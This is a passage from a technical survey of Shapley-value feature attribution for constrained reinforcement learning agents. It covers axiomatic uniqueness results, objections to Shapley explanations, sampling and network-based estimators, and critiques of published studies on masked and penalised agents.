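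When every value changes sign, a linear rule only reverses the signs of the attributions, but the prenucleolus, which is not linear, can also divide the total differently. If the engineer records the same charge as a cost, so that avoiding it changes the value by −5 instead of +5, the prenucleolus gives −2.5 to direction and −1.25 to each distance sensor. The sensors together now have half of the total, although they had no credit when the engineer counted savings.

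For a constrained agent, linearity ensures that attributions do not depend on whether the engineer counts harm or harm avoided. Acharya and de Raaij, however, find additivity harder to defend than symmetry or the null-player axiom. They say that a reasonable rule might break it, which may be true of rules for dividing money among people.

### Uniqueness without linearity

Like Basteck and Huettner, Young (1982) found a substitute for linearity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* replaces both linearity and the null-player axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. This condition requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must also be at least as large. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, and published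 the result in a journal in 1985.

The proof relies on only one consequence of strong monotonicity, which is that a player's share depends on nothing except that player's own marginal contributions. Pintér (2015), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a newer proof that is easy to follow on the hinge game. Distance adds 2 to the empty coalition and 1 to direction. Now consider an artificial game in which direction makes the same contributions as distance:

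| Game | Neither | Distance | Direction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge game minus its baseline | 0 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| Artificial game | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The features are symmetric in the artificial game, so each gets 1.5 by symmetry and efficiency. Distance makes the same contributions in both games, so it must also get 1.5 in the hinge game. Direction gets the remaining 9.5 by efficiency. With more features, Pintér changes the game in steps, each making one more feature interchangeable with the others, until all have equal shares.

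The proof never adds two games. An engineer who accepts efficiency and symmetry, and who thinks a sensor's share should depend only on what that sensor contributes, therefore also has to accept linearity. Equal division fails Young's condition because a feature's share rises whenever the total does, even if other features caused the increase. Young also cites an example by Nimrod Megiddo in which a player's share under the nucleolus, a close relative of the prenucleolus, falls when the only change is that the full coalition is worth more.

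Young's 1982 paper is limited to games in which merging two separate coalitions never lowers their combined value. Return and cost games often lack that property, but Pintér's proof covers all games.

### Which games the axioms must cover

The axioms constrain a single game on its own very little. In the hinge game, neither feature is null and the two are not symmetric, so any two shares that add up to 11, such as 5.5 and 5.5, satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. Linearity rules out the equal split by linking the hinge game to simpler games, so uniqueness depends on which other games the attribution rule has to handle.

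Pintér notes that Shapley's axioms determine a single rule for monotone games, where adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, but not for strictly monotone games, where adding a player always raises it. Strictly monotone games have no null players, so the null-player axiom excludes nothing, and equal division also satisfies all four axioms. The same would happen with cost games if an engineer considered only robots in which every sensor always lowers the cost.

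#### Games that a policy can produce

If the axioms have to hold for every policy and environment, they still fix one attribution, because SVERL's outcome game can take any set of coalition values. For example, it can produce the values of the hinge game as ordinary returns. Suppose each run is a single decision and starts in one of four equally likely states. In the state to explain, one action earns 20 and the other loses 20, and the policy chooses the first with the following probabilities.

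| State | Probability of that action |
|---|---|
| The state to explain | 0.90 |
| Same distance, different direction | 0.45 |
| Same direction, different distance | 0.85 |
| Both different | 0.30 |

An agent that sees only the distance averages the probabilities in the first two rows, which gives 0.675 and an expected return of 20 × 0.675 − 20 × 0.325 = 7. An agent that sees only the direction averages 0.90 and 0.85, which gives an expected return of 15. With no features, the average probability is 0.625 and the expected return is 5. With both features, the expected return is 16.

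The method works for any values and any number of features. The full coalition's value determines the policy in the state to explain. Each smaller coalition then adds one new kind of matching state, and the analyst can choose its probability to give the required average. The rewards only have to be large enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. Every game is therefore the outcome game of some policy, including the unanimity games in the proof.

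#### A single robot

An engineer with one robot may not care how an attribution rule treats other policies. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms fix the attribution for a single game even when they are applied only to the additive group generated by that game's subgames. A subgame keeps only some of the players, and the group contains every game made by adding and subtracting subgames.

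The hinge game shows why this is enough. If the analyst never reveals direction, the value is 5 without distance and 7 with it, so this subgame is 5 + 2 · u_{distance}. If the analyst never reveals distance, the subgame is 5 + 10 · u_{direction}. Subtracting both subgames from the full game and adding back the baseline of 5 leaves −1 · u_{both}. The pieces used in the uniqueness proof therefore all come from the robot's own four coalition values.

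The engineer still has to accept linearity for the differences between these games, even though a difference such as −1 · u_{both} may not describe anything the robot does. If the axioms are applied only to the robot's original game, no theorem guarantees a unique attribution.

### Return and cost as a pair

An analyst can also treat return and cost as one game whose values are pairs. For the two-sensor robot, the (return, cost) pair is (10, 20) with neither feature and (16, 8) with both. Each feature's attribution is also a pair. This seems to allow a rule that mixes the two quantities, for example by giving a sensor extra credit for return because it prevents a lot of cost.

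*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua et al., 2026) states the four axioms for games whose values are lists of m numbers, and proves that the only rule satisfying them applies the ordinary Shapley value to each number separately. Return attributions can therefore depend only on returns, and cost attributions only on costs.

Their proof extends the one that uses unanimity games. In a game where the return never changes and the cost is u_T, a coalition is worth (0, 1) if it contains all of T and (0, 0) otherwise. Features outside T are null players and get (0, 0). Features in T are symmetric, so they get equal pairs, which add up to (0, 1) by efficiency. Each therefore gets (0, 1/|T|), with no credit for return. Any pair-valued game is a constant plus a weighted sum of these games and the matching ones for return, so additivity extends the result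 to all pair-valued games. The robot's attributions are (−2, −8) for distance and (8, −4) for direction.

Suppose a sensor raises the return but never affects the cost. The null-player axiom does not apply to it directly, because a feature is a null player in the paired game only if it changes neither return nor cost. But additivity lets the analyst separate the cost part of the game from the return part. The sensor is a null player in the cost part, so its cost share is zero.

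#### What a coupled rule has to give up

Biccari and colleagues conclude that any rule that mixes outputs must break at least one axiom. The table shows three simple rules that mix the robot's return and cost, with λ = 0.5 in the first.

| How the rule sets return shares | Distance | Direction | Axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts λ times the cost share | (2, −8) | (10, −4) | efficiency |
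| Adds half of the average cost share minus the feature's own | (−1, −8) | (7, −4) | null player |
| Divides the total in proportion to the cost shares | (4, −8) | (2, −4) | linearity |

Subtracting λ times the cost share makes the return shares add up to 12, but the return rises by only 6. The rule based on average cost shares keeps the total at 6. But if the robot also had a sensor that did nothing, the average cost share would be −4, and that sensor would get a return share of −2. The proportional rule gives a useless sensor nothing, but its shares for a sum of two games generally don't equal the sums of its shares in each game. A rule could instead break symmetry by moving return credit between features that share a joint cost term.

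Biccari and colleagues do not claim that such rules are always wrong. They mention weighted versions of efficiency and preferences among outputs as possible starting points for other theories. But such a rule needs its own justification and can't rely on Shapley's theorem.

#### Combining return and cost first

The theorem about pairs does not apply to the combined games from earlier sections. In those games, the analyst first turns each pair into one number, such as R(C) − λK(C), and then divides that number among the features, so each feature gets one number instead of a pair.

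With a hinge penalty, the analyst has to combine reward and cost before dividing the total among the features, as shown earlier, and the resulting attribution still satisfies all four axioms for the hinge game. Under Shapley's theorem, an analyst can therefore combine reward and cost in almost any way when defining the game, but can't mix them when dividing a game whose values are reward-cost pairs.

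Biccari and colleagues also show that if each coalition's return and cost are accurate to within some amount, every share is accurate to within twice that amount. For example, if all four of the robot's simulated costs are within 0.5 of their true values, no cost share is off by more than 1.

One experiment compared a neural network that predicted age, sex and a metabolic risk score with three networks that each predicted one of these, using blood and clinical measurements from 15,931 samples. Training took 89 seconds for the shared network and 249 seconds for the three separate ones. The shared and separate networks ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.95. This suggests that one network could estimate both reward and cost without greatly changing the explanations. It does not test the theorem, because the attributions were calculated separately for each output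 in both cases.

### Objections to Shapley explanations

Critics of Shapley explanations generally accept the theorem but object to what people infer from it. Other rules, such as equal division, also have uniqueness theorems, which is one reason for caution. Casajus tells students that anyone who finds the four axioms plausible has to accept the Shapley value, but a theorem cannot show that the axioms suit a particular purpose.

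#### One agent, many games

The theorem gives one attribution for each game, but many games can be defined for the same agent. Sundararajan and Najmi made this objection to Shapley explanations of ordinary prediction models. Acharya and de Raaij explain that each way of removing features defines a slightly different game, and that researchers still disagree about which one suits which situation. Explaining a constrained agent requires further choices, including whether to explain outcomes or predictions and how to penalise cost.

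The usual reply is that different games suit different questions, so the analyst should choose the question first. This works well for choosing an averaging method but less well for choosing a penalty. An engineer who asks how much each sensor is worth, taking safety into account, has not said whether the penalty should be a hinge or fixed. Reporting return and cost separately avoids that choice.

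#### Questions that attributions do not answer

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that Shapley values are not a natural fit for what people want from explanations. For example, suppose an engineer has room for only two of three sensors. Either of two identical distance sensors lowers the cost by 10, having both lowers it no further, and a direction sensor always lowers it by 4. The cost shares are −5, −5 and −4. Keeping the two distance sensors, which have the largest shares, would lower the cost by 10, but keeping one distance sensor and the direction sensor would lower it by 14.

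The coalition values answer this question directly, and the analyst needs them anyway to calculate exact Shapley values. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the coalition values when there are few features. With 20 features, the full list would be too long to read, so the engineer would have to search it for the best set of a given size.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, methods that satisfy efficiency and linearity can do no better than random guessing at inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour, such as how the output responds to a small change in an input. More data about the attributions would not remove this limit.

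Suppose two models estimate a robot's cost from a single feature, its distance to an obstacle, which takes four equally common values.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate A | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Estimate B | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

At a distance of 2, both models estimate a cost of 4, which is 1 above average, so distance has a share of +1 in both. If the robot moves back to a distance of 3, model A's estimate falls to 2 and model B's rises to 6. The share therefore doesn't show whether moving back would lower the estimated cost.

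Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. Here, one more query at a distance of 3 is enough to answer the question.

#### Logical relevance

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva object that Shapley explanations can give credit to features that are logically irrelevant to a decision. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) build on this objection in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A feature that appears in no such set is irrelevant in this sense, and Biradar and colleagues require its score to be zero.

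For example, suppose a car brakes if its obstacle alarm is on or its driver presses the pedal. In the case being explained, the alarm is on and the driver is not pressing the pedal. The alarm alone guarantees braking, so it is the only abductive explanation and the pedal is irrelevant. Now suppose the alarm and the pedal are each on half the time, independently of each other. The prediction game's values, shown with the shares they produce, differ from those of a game based only on whether the known features guarantee braking.

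| Game | Neither | Alarm | Pedal | Both | Share of alarm | Share of pedal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Guarantee | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pedal gets −0.125 in the prediction game because an observer who knows only that the driver is not pressing it thinks braking is less likely. The pedal is therefore not a null player in that game, so Shapley's axiom does not require its share to be zero. Biradar and colleagues nevertheless count nonzero scores of this kind as a failure of SHAP's null-feature property.

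In the guarantee game, the Shapley value gives zero to every feature that Huang and Marques-Silva would call irrelevant. If adding a feature to a coalition creates a guarantee, then some minimal guaranteeing set must include that feature. A feature in no such set therefore never changes a coalition's value, which makes it a null player. Their objection applies to the prediction game, not to the Shapley formula, and an analyst who cares about guarantees can use the guarantee game instead.

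Biradar and colleagues instead propose three scores based on abductive explanations, and prove that each is the only score that satisfies its own list of properties. We can compare the three on the robot with a direction reading and two distance sensors, A and B, by treating staying within the budget as the output. The minimal sets of features that keep the robot within its budget are direction with A and direction with B.

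| Score | Direction | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of minimal sets that contain the feature | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same count, with each set weighted by 1 over its size | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 over the size of the smallest set that contains the feature | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of staying within budget | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Direction is twice as important as each distance sensor under the first two scores, equally important under the third, and four times as important under the Shapley value.

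Scores based on guarantees suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan or apply the brakes. Expected cost can take any value, so the engineer first has to turn it into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot is within its budget. The answer doesn't show how much cost each sensor prevents. Biradar and colleagues add that finding abductive explanations is computationally intractable for most common types of model, so these scores are hard to calculate too.

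## Computing the attributions, and studies of constrained agents

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. A robot with 16 features has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 coalitions, and one with 36 has about 69 billion. In the outcome game, each coalition has its own policy, and the analyst has to simulate runs of that policy to measure its return and cost. At 1,000 runs per coalition, a robot with 16 features needs about 66 million runs.

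In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms, which differ in how they hide features and in how they avoid evaluating every coalition. Some are fast because they use the structure of a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network. An engineer can apply these to a learned cost estimate, but not to an outcome game, whose values come from a simulator. The others need only the coalition values, so they work for any game, but they are slower and their results contain random error.

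### A shortcut for a single state

The local outcome game often needs far fewer runs than the count above suggests, because it changes the agent's behaviour only in the state s that the analyst is explaining. If the agent never returns to s, a coalition affects only the probabilities of the next action, and

R_s(C) = Σ π_C(a | s) · Q_r(s, a),

where Q_r(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its usual policy. The cost game has the same form, with the expected cost Q_c(s, a) in place of Q_r(s, a). A robot with four actions therefore needs only four sets of runs, one for each action, and these serve all 65,536 coalitions in both games.

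If the agent can return to s, the analyst stops each run at the first return. Let u_a be the expected discounted reward up to that point after action a, and let g_a be the expected discount factor at the return, counted as zero for runs that never return. Each return restarts the same problem, so

R_s(C) = Σ π_C(a | s) u_a / (1 − Σ π_C(a | s) g_a).

The formula is easy to check in state 1 of the small grid, where north is blocked. Going east earns 6 and the agent never returns, while trying to go north loses 1 and leaves the agent in state 1. If the agent goes east with probability p, the formula gives (6p − (1 − p))/p = 7 − 1/p. This is 0 at p = 1/7 and 4 at p = 1/3, the same values as before.

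The shortcut does not work for a global game, which hides features in every state. Even with the shortcut, the analyst must calculate a coalition policy for every coalition. This is feasible for 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, but not for 36. With that many, the analyst has to sample coalitions.

### Sampling orders and fitting shares

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over joining orders. The analyst draws a random order, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the value, and averages the results over many orders. With 16 features, each order passes through 17 coalitions, but the empty and full ones are the same in every order. Two hundred orders therefore use at most 3,002 coalitions, less than 5% of the total.

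The sampling error depends on how much a feature's contribution varies between orders, so penalties that make features interact require more orders for the same accuracy. The two-sensor robot's features do not interact under a linear penalty, so a single order gives the exact attributions. Under the fixed charge of 5, the distance reading contributes −2 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, for an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A hundred random orders give a standard error of 0.25, and halving it takes four times as many.

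The weighted least-squares method instead looks for the shares whose sums best match the coalition values. It minimises

Σ k(C) · [v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ_i]²,

where the inner sum covers the features in C, and the shares must add up to v(F) − v(∅). The outer sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones, with weights

k(C) = (n − 1) / [N(C) · |C| · (n − |C|)],

where N(C) is the number of coalitions of the same size as C. With these weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley value. In the hinge game, distance alone is worth 2 above the baseline, direction alone 10, and both together 11. The problem is then to minimise (2 − φ₁)² + (10 − φ₂)² with φ₁ + φ₂ = 11. The best fit lowers each number by 0.5, giving the familiar 1.5 and 9.5.

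KernelSHAP, the version in the SHAP software, solves this problem on a random sample of coalitions. It draws very small and very large coalitions most often. With 16 features, just under a third of the draws contain a single feature or all but one.

Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, consider KernelSHAP more efficient than permutation sampling because every coalition value helps to estimate every feature's share. In permutation sampling, a value affects only the feature that has just joined and the one that joins next. They also found that KernelSHAP adds avoidable noise by weighting each coalition by how often it was sampled. Replacing these random weights with fixed ones cut the number of coalitions needed for the same accuracy by 5% to 50%. Their experiments used prediction models for tabular data, so the saving may differ for simulated returns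 and costs.

### One set of runs for reward and cost

Every simulated run produces both a return and a cost, so the two games can share their runs, and they can also share their sampled coalitions. Olsen and Jullum write the least-squares solution as a matrix multiplied by the list of coalition values, and the matrix depends only on which coalitions are in the sample. If the analyst applies the same matrix to R, K and R − λK, each estimated combined attribution equals the estimated return attribution minus λ times the estimated cost attribution, as with the true attributions, even if the estimates are inaccurate. This equality generally does not hold if each game uses a separate sample.

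Sharing runs has the small drawback of making the combined value noisier when the same chance event lowers the return and raises the cost. When the road-sign vehicle guesses at the second junction, a wrong turn lowers the return by 10 and raises the cost by 1. The standard deviation is 5 for the return and 0.5 for the cost. With λ = 2, the standard deviation of the combined value is 5 + 2 × 0.5 = 6 for shared runs, but only √(5² + 1²) ≈ 5.1 if return and cost come from separate sets of runs.

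Separate sets need twice as many runs, though. With all of those runs in one shared set, the comparable figure falls to 6/√2 ≈ 4.2. For the same total number of runs, an equal split between return and cost is never better than a shared set, because (a + b)²/2 is never larger than a² + b².

### Rare violations

Constraint costs are hard to estimate if violations are rare. Suppose a run has a cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and that 1% of runs contain one. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is

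√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.14 points. If a sensor lowers the violation rate from 1.05% to 1%, its true contribution of −0.05 points is about a third of the standard error, and the estimate will have the wrong sign more than a third of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the contribution would take about 325,000 runs of each coalition. With only 100 runs, there is a 37% chance of seeing no violations at all, and the analyst would record a cost of zero.

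A Shapley value averages many contributions, which removes some of this noise. If all 65,536 coalitions have violation rates near 1% and the analyst runs each 10,000 times, the standard error of each attribution is about 0.013 points. But this takes 655 million runs, most of them on medium-sized coalitions that individually have almost no effect on the result. The analyst could get the same accuracy from about 20 million runs by repeatedly drawing a new random order and running each of its 17 coalitions once.

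Pairing the runs can reduce the standard error further. The analyst simulates the robot with and without the sensor under the same random events, such as pedestrians crossing at the same times. If the sensor prevents a violation in 0.05% of pairs and makes no difference in the rest, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.02 percentage points, instead of 0.14 without pairing. The benefit is smaller if the two runs diverge early, because the robot then meets different hazards in each.

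For a single state, the analyst may be able to estimate a rare cost by forcing the dangerous action. Suppose the robot takes some action with probability 0.1%, and the action leads to a collision half the time. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the action would come up about 10 times. The analyst can instead make the robot take it in 1,000 runs, estimate its cost accurately, and multiply by the action's probability under each coalition policy. This doesn't help if every action carries the same small risk.

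### Training a network to produce attributions

These estimators repeat the whole computation for each state. FastSVERL, the method in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, trains neural networks that estimate attributions for all states. For the outcome game it uses three networks in sequence. The first estimates the coalition policy from states in which placeholders replace the hidden features. The second estimates the return R_s(C). It takes the explained state and the visible features as extra inputs, so one network can be trained for all combinations of state and coalition instead of one for each. The third, called the Shapley model, takes a state and outputs a share for every feature. It is trained by weighted least squares on random states and coalitions, and can then compute a state's attributions in a single pass.

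None of FastSVERL's experiments includes a constraint cost. To add one, an engineer would train a second copy of the return network on the cost signal, and a second Shapley model on that network's output. The coalition policy network could stay the same.

#### Correcting the total

The Shapley model does not have to satisfy efficiency while it trains. Afterwards, FastSVERL compares the sum of its outputs with v(F) − v(∅) and divides the difference equally among the features:

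φ_i = φ̂_i + (1/n) · [v(F) − v(∅) − Σ φ̂_j],

where φ̂_i is the model's output for feature i. With perfect training, this gives the exact Shapley values. Take the robot with a direction reading and two identical distance sensors, which saves a charge of 5 if it has the direction and at least one distance sensor. The best unconstrained fit gives 3 to direction and 0.5 to each distance sensor, for a total of 4. Adding 1/3 to each gives 3.33, 0.83 and 0.83, as required.

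With imperfect training, the correction restores the sum but may leave individual shares wrong. The two-sensor robot's true cost shares are −8 for distance and −4 for direction. If the model outputs −6 and −4, the correction subtracts 1 from each, giving −7 and −5, which makes direction's correct share wrong. If the model outputs −6 and −6, the total is already correct and both errors remain. The correction can also give a nonzero share to a sensor with no effect. If the total is accurate, the correction never increases the sum of the squared errors, so it is still worth making. But when violations are rare, the total is a noisy estimate, and the correction spreads that noise to every feature's share.

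#### Accuracy and scale

Beechey and Şimşek first tested FastSVERL on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. All three networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01. A network that learned from another network's estimates was less accurate than one that learned from exact values, so errors build up from one network to the next. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the networks for behaviour and prediction attributions would be exact with perfect training, but they have no such proof for the return network because convergence results are generally unknown for deep reinforcement learning.

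The return network may not always be necessary. In Mastermind, every guess fills another row of the board, so no state repeats. The shortcut above would then need only an ordinary Q-value for each action to calculate R_s(C) for any coalition.

A mean squared error of 0.01 would also be far too large for rare costs. If every feature's share of a violation probability is below 0.1 in absolute value, a model that always outputs zero has an error below 0.01, so an engineer would have to compare the error with the size of the shares.

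In a second test, on grids with different numbers of dimensions, the amount of training grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features had little effect on it. Beechey and Şimşek then trained behaviour attributions for much larger versions of Mastermind, with ten runs of each.

| Features | States, at least | Training updates, coalition policy | Training updates, Shapley model |
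|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The number of updates barely changes while the number of states grows by a factor of several thousand. But Beechey and Şimşek point out that these results show only that training converges, since nobody can calculate the exact values for comparison. They also examined one position in the largest game. The most recent guesses had the most influence on the agent's next move and the unused rows had none, which is plausible for a good player.

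The final training loss is not a reliable sign of accuracy either, because even a perfect Shapley model can have a positive loss if three or more features interact. In the example with a direction reading and two distance sensors, the best possible fit has an average squared error of 2.5. Beechey and Şimşek write that a loss of zero would mean the model has learned to explain the estimated coalition values, but the final losses for outcome attributions in the three large games were 0.16, 0.63 and 0.76. Poor training, stronger interactions or larger rewards could all explain the increase.

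#### Old data and changing agents

The networks should train on states in proportion to how often the trained agent visits them, but new runs can be expensive or dangerous. FastSVERL can instead reuse the agent's training history. It weights each recorded step by the probability of its action under the current policy, divided by the action's probability under the policy that chose it. In the small Mastermind game, this reduced the error, though fresh data gave a lower one. In a small grid, the weights helped only when Beechey and Şimşek rescaled them to add up to 1 in each batch. Without rescaling, the results were worse than with no weights.

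These weights correct for differences in actions but not fully for differences in which states the agent visits. This could be a serious problem for constrained agents. Suppose a robot spends 20% of its time near obstacles early in training and 1% at the end, but acts the same way near obstacles throughout. The weights for those states are then all close to 1, so dangerous states are still 20 times as common in the early data as at the end of training, and the estimated coalition policy will be wrong.

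FastSVERL can also train its networks alongside an agent that is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek tried 1, 2, 10 and 50 updates of the explanation networks for each update of the agent. With 1 or 2 updates, errors jumped when the agent suddenly improved, but with 10 or 50 they stayed fairly low. In Lagrangian training, a change in λ can also make the attributions out of date by changing the policy. If λ changes only in the analysis, the networks don't need more training, provided that reward and cost have separate networks.

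Beechey and Şimşek found that the Shapley model can learn behaviour and prediction attributions without the network that estimates coalition values. Each training step uses the agent's output in one random matching state instead of an estimated average over all matching states, and the noise averages out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate attributions. It saves little time for outcome attributions because most of the training time goes to the return network.

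### Agents with masks and agents with penalties

*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of attributions in constrained agents. MEC stands for multi-access edge computing, in which nearby computers process data for phones or vehicles. In the paper's simulation, vehicles on a 20-kilometre stretch of highway send safety-critical sensing tasks to roadside computers, called hosts, and an agent chooses a host for each task. A choice is infeasible if the host lacks the processor, memory or disk capacity, or if the task has to move and the agent leaves it where it is. The constraint applies to every action, with no budget for occasional violations.

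Sayegh and colleagues trained two kinds of agent with the same network and training settings, using five random seeds for each. The first kind had a mask that set the probability of every infeasible action to zero. The second kind could choose any action but received a fixed penalty for an infeasible one.

| | Masked agents | Penalised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps until the reward levelled off | about 500,000 | about 900,000 |
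| Final reward | about 280 | 240 to 250 |
| Infeasible choices | none | near 65% at the peak, about 3% at the end |
| Feasibility features' portion of the attribution | 0.519 ± 0.056 | 0.597 ± 0.027 |

The last row comes from applying SHAP to the trained policies. Sayegh and colleagues divided the inputs into feasibility features and optimisation features. Feasibility features determine which choices are allowed, and include each host's identity and free capacity, the task's requirements and its current host. Optimisation features affect only how good an allowed choice is, and include the vehicle's position, speed and heading, its distance to each host and each host's load. For each state, they summed the absolute attributions of the feasibility features and divided that sum by the total for all features, then averaged this ratio over many states. The two kinds of agent differed most in the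 attribution to the hosts' identity and capacity.

They then tested the agents outside the training range of 2 to 5 hosts and 5 to 30 vehicles. In one test they added hosts but kept the total capacity the same, so each host could take fewer tasks. With up to 6 hosts, the masked agents placed a slightly larger proportion of tasks than the penalised agents. From 7 hosts upwards, the masked agents' acceptance rate dropped sharply, while the penalised agents' rate fell more gradually. With more vehicles, both kinds did worse, but the masked agents declined faster. As hosts were added, the penalised agents' attribution ratio stayed between about 0.58 and 0.60, while the masked agents' ratio fluctuated more.

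Sayegh and colleagues conclude that masking speeds up training but leaves the policy less sensitive to the constraints, and therefore less robust. The robustness tests are good evidence that high reward in training conditions does not guarantee good performance elsewhere, but the attribution results are weaker evidence about why it doesn't.

One reason is that the ranges in the table, 0.463 to 0.575 and 0.570 to 0.624, overlap slightly, and the paper does not define its ± values. If they are standard deviations across the five seeds, the difference of 0.078 is about 2.8 standard errors, which would be fairly convincing. If they are standard errors, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

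The paper also gives no reference point for the ratio. By its definitions, a state with five hosts has 6 × 5 + 10 = 40 inputs, of which 4 × 5 + 4 = 24 are feasibility features. If every input had the same attribution, the ratio would be 0.60, almost exactly the penalised agents' 0.597. That result therefore does not show that the penalised agents rely disproportionately on feasibility features, although the masked agents do seem to rely on them less.

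The grouping is partly a matter of judgement. A host's load counts as an optimisation feature, but a heavily loaded host probably has little free capacity, and correlated features can share credit. Sayegh and colleagues call the split functional rather than strict, and suggest testing other groupings. The axioms' guarantees also do not apply to the ratio, because it divides one sum of absolute values by another. For example, random error in the SHAP estimates gives even an unused input a positive absolute attribution. If the error is similar for every input, it pulls the ratio towards 0.60.

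More fundamentally, the attributions explain which host the policy chooses, but not how it avoids infeasible choices, since it could use the hosts' free capacity mainly to spread the load. A cost game would test constraint awareness more directly. The analyst would assign a cost of 1 to each infeasible choice, switch off the mask while hiding features, and measure how much each input reduces the number of infeasible choices. If left on, the mask, like any safety filter, would make every share zero.

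The study also does not show that a higher ratio makes an agent more robust, since masking could have caused the differences in ratio and robustness independently. Comparing agents of the same kind could test whether those with higher ratios are more robust to new conditions, but five seeds are too few for a firm answer.

### A penalty inside the Q-value

When *SafeRL-Lite* trains an agent with its optional violation penalty, its SHAP values describe only the expected return net of that penalty. For a fixed policy and an accurate Q-value, each feature's share is φ_i(Q_r) − λφ_i(Q_c), where Q_r is the expected return without the penalty and Q_c is the expected number of later violations, discounted in the same way.

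An engineer could recover the two parts, because the library already logs every violation. The engineer would train a second estimator on the logged violations under the same policy, then apply KernelSHAP to both estimates with the same sample of coalitions. Adding λ times a feature's violation share to its combined share would give its share of the ordinary return.

The published averages for the pole-balancing test would be hard to split into return and penalty parts, even with this extra estimator. All four are positive, and they are probably averages of absolute values, because positive and negative attributions would tend to cancel in a signed average. Linearity does not hold for absolute values. For example, if a feature's shares of return and penalty cancel in every state, its average combined attribution is zero, however large the two shares are.

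Another problem is that the library's safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the one that violates the constraints least. If the agent learns as though it had taken its original action, the Q-value for that action will reflect the results of the safer replacement, and attributing that Q-value to input features can't show that the original action is unsafe.

The test is small, with one task and 200 training episodes. Violations fell and the attributions stabilized during training, which the paper presents as a synergy between safety and interpretability. However, attributions of almost any learned estimate will stabilize as the estimate does. The paper also identifies the first two inputs as the pole's angle and angular velocity, but in the standard version of this task they are the cart's position and velocity. Unless the library reorders the inputs, some of the paper's plots are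 labelled with the wrong features.

### Dividing constraint cost among features

No published study appears to have calculated Shapley values that divide a separate constraint cost among an agent's state features. Existing work comes close in several ways, and some of it could be combined.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains language models with a reward model, which scores a finished text by how much people would probably like it. The players are segments of the text, such as words, phrases or sentences, and each segment's approximate Shapley value becomes its reward, in place of a single score at the end. Training also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, based on a measure called KL divergence. This penalty is left out of the game because it is already a sum of separate amounts for each token, or piece of a word. Compared with standard training,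 the method raised the average score from 6.86 to 9.27 for writing positive film reviews, from 1.60 to 4.35 for summaries and from 6.93 to 7.31 for following instructions. Language-model judges preferred its summaries 61.2% of the time and its responses to instructions 56.3% of the time. These results show that Shapley values can be a useful training signal, but they do not show whether the values are good explanations.

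Other methods attribute actions or estimated reward to state features, but not constraint cost. Like *ReShap*, *XRL-LLM* (2026) explains a policy's actions, in this case those of an agent that controls voltage in a power network. It computes the attributions with KernelSHAP and uses a language model to put them into words. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* attributes estimated reward and uses the results to adjust the agent's training.

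*TraCeS* (2025) divides responsibility for constraint violations among time steps rather than features. It learns a cost for each step from labels that apply to whole runs. Because that cost depends on what happened earlier in the run, attributing it to features would require including a summary of the history as one of the players.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses decision trees over features to explain the judgements of an agent's shield, which blocks actions that are too risky. For example, an operator can ask why a vehicle at position 3 may not keep its speed when there is an object at position 7. The tree gives conditions under which the action is unsafe, but not how much each feature adds to the risk. The method also needs a model of the environment and a formal definition of safety.

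The safety-cost estimator from Shefin and colleagues is the most promising starting point, because it works for any fixed policy and does not need access to the policy's internals. An engineer could apply KernelSHAP to it directly, but for a very safe agent the attributions might all be close to zero, as with any prediction game. A better use would be in the shortcut for a single state. The estimator gives the expected cost of each action, Q_c(s, a), and FastSVERL's first network gives the coalition policy. If the agent does not return to the state,

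K_s(C) = Σ π_C(a | s) · Q_c(s, a),

and KernelSHAP can divide the result among the features.

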